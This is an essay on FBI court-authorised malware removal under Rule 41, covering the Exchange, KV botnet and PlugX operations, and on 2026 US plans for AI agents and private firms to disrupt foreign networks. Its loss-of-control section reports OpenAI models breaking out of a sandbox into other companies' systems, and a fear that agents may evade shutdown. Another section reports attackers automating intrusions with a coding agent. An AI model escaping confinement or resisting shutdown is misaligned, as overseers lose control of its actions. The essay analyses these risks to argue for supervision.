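Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Judges could normally authorise a search only in their own district, which made it hard to deal with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 and lifted this restriction when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. In the second case, one judge can approve a remote search of all the damaged computers.

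The amendment kept the ordinary limits on a warrant. According to CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, a warrant must identify what officers may search and seize, and give them no more than 14 days to carry it out. Officers must also make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy, though a judge can let them delay giving the copy, normally by up to 30 days.

The rule allows officers to search computers and to "seize or copy" information, but it does not provide for repairing them. The FBI therefore treats deleting malicious software as a seizure. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, an agent relied on a 1978 Supreme Court case about a search of a student newspaper to argue that hackers had turned each infected router into an instrument of crime, which the government may seize even from an innocent owner. Judges approved warrants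 of this kind in all three of the following operations, although one could object that a seizure usually takes something away, whereas here the government changes a machine that stays in somebody's home.

### Three clean-up operations

In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return. Hundreds of these shells remained in the United States at the end of March. In the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an agent explains that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove them, because the file names were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill. The FBI entered a password into each web shell, copied the shell as evidence and sent a command through it that deleted it.

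The warrant listed the web shells by file path and allowed the FBI to act only on those files. The Justice Department acknowledged that the FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other hacking tools. The warrant's limit kept agents out of people's email but left the servers open to another break-in.

The KV botnet consisted mostly of old Cisco and NetGear routers in American homes and small offices. Chinese state-sponsored hackers used them as relays, so that attacks on American targets seemed to come from nearby. In December 2023 a judge let the FBI find the infected routers by sending a query in the malware's protocol, which uninfected routers could not answer. The FBI could then delete the malware, stop the hackers' private connection and block traffic to the rest of the botnet. According to a companion Justice Department affidavit, the blocks applied to ports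 the router did not normally use.

Owners could easily undo the FBI's blocks by restarting their routers, but this also left the routers vulnerable to reinfection. Most owners did not know their routers had ever been infected.

PlugX is malware that lets hackers steal files from Windows computers. One variant could receive commands only from a server at a fixed address, and French police had gained access to that server. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes how infected computers contacted the server and received a self-delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX.

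| | Exchange, 2021 | KV botnet, 2023–24 | PlugX, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted machines | Exchange servers in the US with listed web shells | Infected Cisco and NetGear routers in the US | US computers infected with one variant |
| Permitted commands | Copy and delete the web shell | Delete the malware, block its connections, stop its private connection | Self-delete |
| Duration | 14 days from 9 April | 14 days | Nine 14-day warrants, from 28 August to 3 January |
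| Machines cleaned | Hundreds | Hundreds | About 4,258 computers and networks |
| How owners were to learn | FBI email, or through internet providers | Directly or through providers, plus public notices | Through providers, plus public notices |

The PlugX warrants show how renewal can work as a real check. Before the ninth warrant, the agent told the judge that the FBI had sent the command to thousands of addresses, that the rate of disinfection was steady, and that many infected machines remained. A renewable cap on missile engagements needs the same kind of report.

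Notice to the computers' owners was slower, because the FBI asked to delay it until 11 January 2025. Someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in August 2024 may have waited more than four months to be told. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* came out on 31 January 2024, eight weeks after the judge approved the KV operation. In both cases the FBI argued that early publicity would let the hackers change their malware.

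The limit on place was the hardest to check. The FBI used registration records and network addresses to judge whether the Exchange servers were in the United States, and called them "presumptively" American. It also used addresses to find American computers infected with PlugX. A laptop in Toronto that reached the internet through its owner's office in Chicago could have looked American. Deleting malware from it would probably have helped the owner, but the judge had not authorised it.

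### Operations in 2026

In April 2026 the Justice Department announced a similar operation against Russian military intelligence, which had changed the settings of TP-Link routers to send some users to fake login pages. The FBI reset those settings and blocked the hackers' access. The routers were in more than 23 states, and their owners could undo the FBI's changes with a factory reset. Officials did not disclose the number of routers, according to MeriTalk, so outsiders cannot judge how large the grant of authority was.

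The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the FBI, with court authorisation, removed malware from more than 100 servers that had spread Gootloader, including hijacked WordPress sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, worked with internet providers to find infected systems and help notify their owners. Leaving most of the cleaning to owners is slower but needs no authority over their machines.

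### A warrant beside a kill box

| | Kill box | Clean-up warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An area on a shared grid and the airspace above it | The United States, usually judged from network addresses |
| Time | An announced start and duration | At most 14 days, then a new application |
| Target class | Lawful targets on the surface | Machines with one particular infection |
| Permitted action | Air attack, and sometimes surface fire | Only the listed commands |
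| Number of engagements | No cap in the measure itself | No cap for KV or PlugX; a fixed list for Exchange |
| Who approves | The commander whom the attacks support | A judge outside the FBI |
| Trial on a copy of the target | None | Before the operation |
| Notice to the owner | None | Required, but often delayed |

Both measures remove the need to seek new approval for each target. But a warrant defines the target class and the permitted action much more tightly, and the person who approves it gains nothing from the operation.

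A pilot over an open kill box still has to decide whether a lorry belongs to the enemy. The KV command needed no such judgement, since only infected routers could receive it. But this safeguard depends on a channel that the hackers built and can change, and hackers sometimes try to block such operations. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* says that hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI from disrupting a botnet of more than 200,000 devices.

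Advance testing has no real counterpart in a kill box, because nobody can rehearse an attack on a copy of the particular lorry. The FBI tested its KV commands on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet. Tests can still miss rare faults. A command that fails on 1% of machines has about a 5% chance of working on all 300 machines in a random sample (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On 4,258 computers, a 1% failure rate would mean about 43 failures. The Justice Department says that the KV and PlugX commands did not affect legitimate functions, but it has published no independent count of faults.

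Friendly troops and other aircraft stay out of a kill box while it is open. These warrants don't keep anyone else off a router, so its owner, an internet provider and another country's police could all be working on it when the FBI's command arrives.

For all three warrants, people wrote and tested the commands, and a judge could read what the commands would do. None of the warrants describes software that chooses its own response. An agent that decided only when to send an approved command could fit this arrangement fairly easily, but one that wrote a new command for each machine could not, because neither the judge nor the testers would have seen that command.

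### The March 2026 strategy

American policy is moving towards broader authority than these warrants give. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, released on 6 March 2026, promises to adopt agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". "Disruption" suggests action against an attacker's systems as well as protection of one's own. The strategy also promises to "unleash the private sector" by creating incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks.

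The strategy contains no limits on place, duration or target class for AI agents. The only qualification in the sentence about them is the word "securely". The lack of limits is less alarming because a strategy sets priorities and does not itself authorise anyone to enter a computer, so the limits would have to come from later documents. Each of the strategy's six pillars also mirrors earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026).

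### Private companies acting for the government

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), issued on 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. Companies act under contract, on the government's behalf and under its supervision. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security each appoint a director, and a company may not act until the directors have reviewed its plan and approved it in writing.

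The public text limits these operations in some ways and leaves others open:

- **Place.** There is no list of permitted countries or networks. A company must stop if it finds that it has unintentionally targeted a computer in the United States, or one that an American controls, so the area is roughly everywhere else.
- **Time.** There is no maximum duration for an operation.
- **Target class.** The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. Groups that are part of a foreign government, or that one "wholly" operates, are excluded.
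- **Action.** Companies may manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data. The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

A company that exceeds the approved limits must stop, minimise the consequences and report at once. This resembles the Pentagon's rule that an autonomous weapon must stop or get further input from its operator, though that directive excludes cyber capabilities. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company loses if it breaks its contract.

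The programme requires written approval for every operation, so it looks more like a missile battery under centralised control than an open kill box. How much freedom an approval gives depends on the size of the operation, which could range from wiping one server to dismantling a ransomware group over six months, with thousands of decisions along the way. The memorandum has a classified annex and called for detailed procedures within 60 days. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) advised companies to wait for those procedures. They were due in mid-October, but it is unclear whether the government has issued them, so there may be limits on duration or networks that are not public.

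The public memorandum requires a court's permission only where American or international law already requires it. Unlike the clean-up warrants, it does not require a test on a copy of the target or notice to a foreign owner whose machine the criminals had hijacked.

It does not mention AI either. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that nothing in it excludes AI agents, and says the administration is probably open to companies using them.

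### The case for letting agents act outside

The clean-up operations provide the best argument for letting an agent act on other people's computers. Owners of infected routers usually did not know anything was wrong, and many Exchange servers stayed infected weeks after Microsoft had published a fix. Until the machines were cleaned, hackers could use them to attack other people. An agent that recognised a known infection and sent a tested command could shorten that period from months to minutes.

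Attackers are also automating. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets in 2025 and automated 80 to 90% of the work. A defender who needs an affidavit for every response will struggle to keep up with such attacks.

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that some companies have intelligence on criminals that rivals a state's and want to use it. CSIS broadly supports the programme but would start with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

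Acting faster would not always have helped much. In the PlugX operation, the FBI had to wait for infected computers to contact the server, which took months however quickly the FBI replied. A judge's approval also takes little time compared with the years that some infections last. The argument for speed is strongest with a fast-spreading worm, which also leaves the least time to test a command.

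### Machines in other countries

The FBI's three warrants covered only American computers, which avoided most questions of sovereignty. When an operation extended to other countries, police in each country could act on machines in their own territory. France led the PlugX operation from a server its police had gained access to, and the FBI dealt with American computers. FBI agent Newman's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* describes a similar arrangement against the Emotet botnet, in which foreign police replaced a file on a server in their own jurisdiction.

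An agent that acts alone abroad has no such partner. France interprets the law covered by the *Tallinn Manual* to mean that merely entering a server in Lyon would breach French sovereignty. Most of the machines in question would be in grey cyberspace. The memorandum requires the programme to respect America's international obligations but leaves the government to decide what those obligations are.

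Supporters can reply that a country which leaves a ransomware server running has little ground for complaint. This argument is more persuasive when the country knows about the server and refuses to act than when nobody has told it. An agent could therefore send evidence to that country's authorities and wait for a set period before asking permission to do more.

### Mistaken attribution

A network address shows where an attack last came from, which may be a victim's router. If a bank's agent had struck back at the source of an attack through the KV botnet, it could have disabled a family's internet connection while the hackers moved to the next router. The clean-up warrants avoided this problem by authorising action against the infection and leaving investigators to determine who was behind it. The August memorandum instead defines its targets by who they are, which is much harder to check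 than whether a device is infected.

Its rule for doubtful cases makes this worse. Officials must assume that a group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one unless there is "clear intelligence" to the contrary, so missing evidence widens the permission, as it does in a weapons free zone.

CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding action against state-associated groups, but the wording is looser. A gang that takes some orders from Russian intelligence but also steals for itself is not "wholly" operated by Russia, so it would qualify as a target. CSIS says that separating criminals from the state could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may have passed. It recommends that officials give companies a list of permitted targets. A list would also work well for an agent, since checking a name against it needs no judgement. Someone would still have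 to match each machine to a name.

### Escalation and loss of control

To prevent a crisis, the memorandum bans operations that are likely to kill or to count as a use of force. Officials judge that likelihood when they approve an operation, but a foreign government will respond to what it sees, and may mistake a company's attack on a criminal server for an American attack on the state.

AI agents could make such mistakes more frequent and harder to stop. *When AI Runs the Operations* draws on a report about highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, defined as systems that can run operations which now take tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. One fear is that an operation spreads too far, or looks like an attack on a rival's nuclear command system, before anyone can explain it. Another is that operators lose control, because an agent good at evading an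 opponent's defences may also be good at avoiding shutdown.

In 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke into other companies' systems while pursuing a narrow test task, even though OpenAI had tried to confine them to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The failure of this technical barrier is good evidence against relying solely on limits on where an agent may act, especially if those limits exist only in its instructions.

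The proposals in the two Just Security articles mostly concern supervision. *When AI Runs the Operations* rejects a total ban as unrealistic. It proposes that states promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems, and that senior officials approve high-risk operations with a written assessment of the dangers. *AI-Cyber Operations* lists eight safeguards for the new programme, including trials on simulated networks, live monitoring, a means of shutting the agent down and logs that nobody can alter. It also proposes narrowing the set of targets. None of the eight sets a maximum duration or specifies which networks an agent may enter.

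Those two limits would be easy to add. An approval could name the networks and expire after 14 days, as a warrant does, and the checker that holds the agent's credentials could enforce both. The company would have to show what the agent had done before asking for another 14 days. For machines abroad, the approval could also record which government had agreed to the operation, or that none had.
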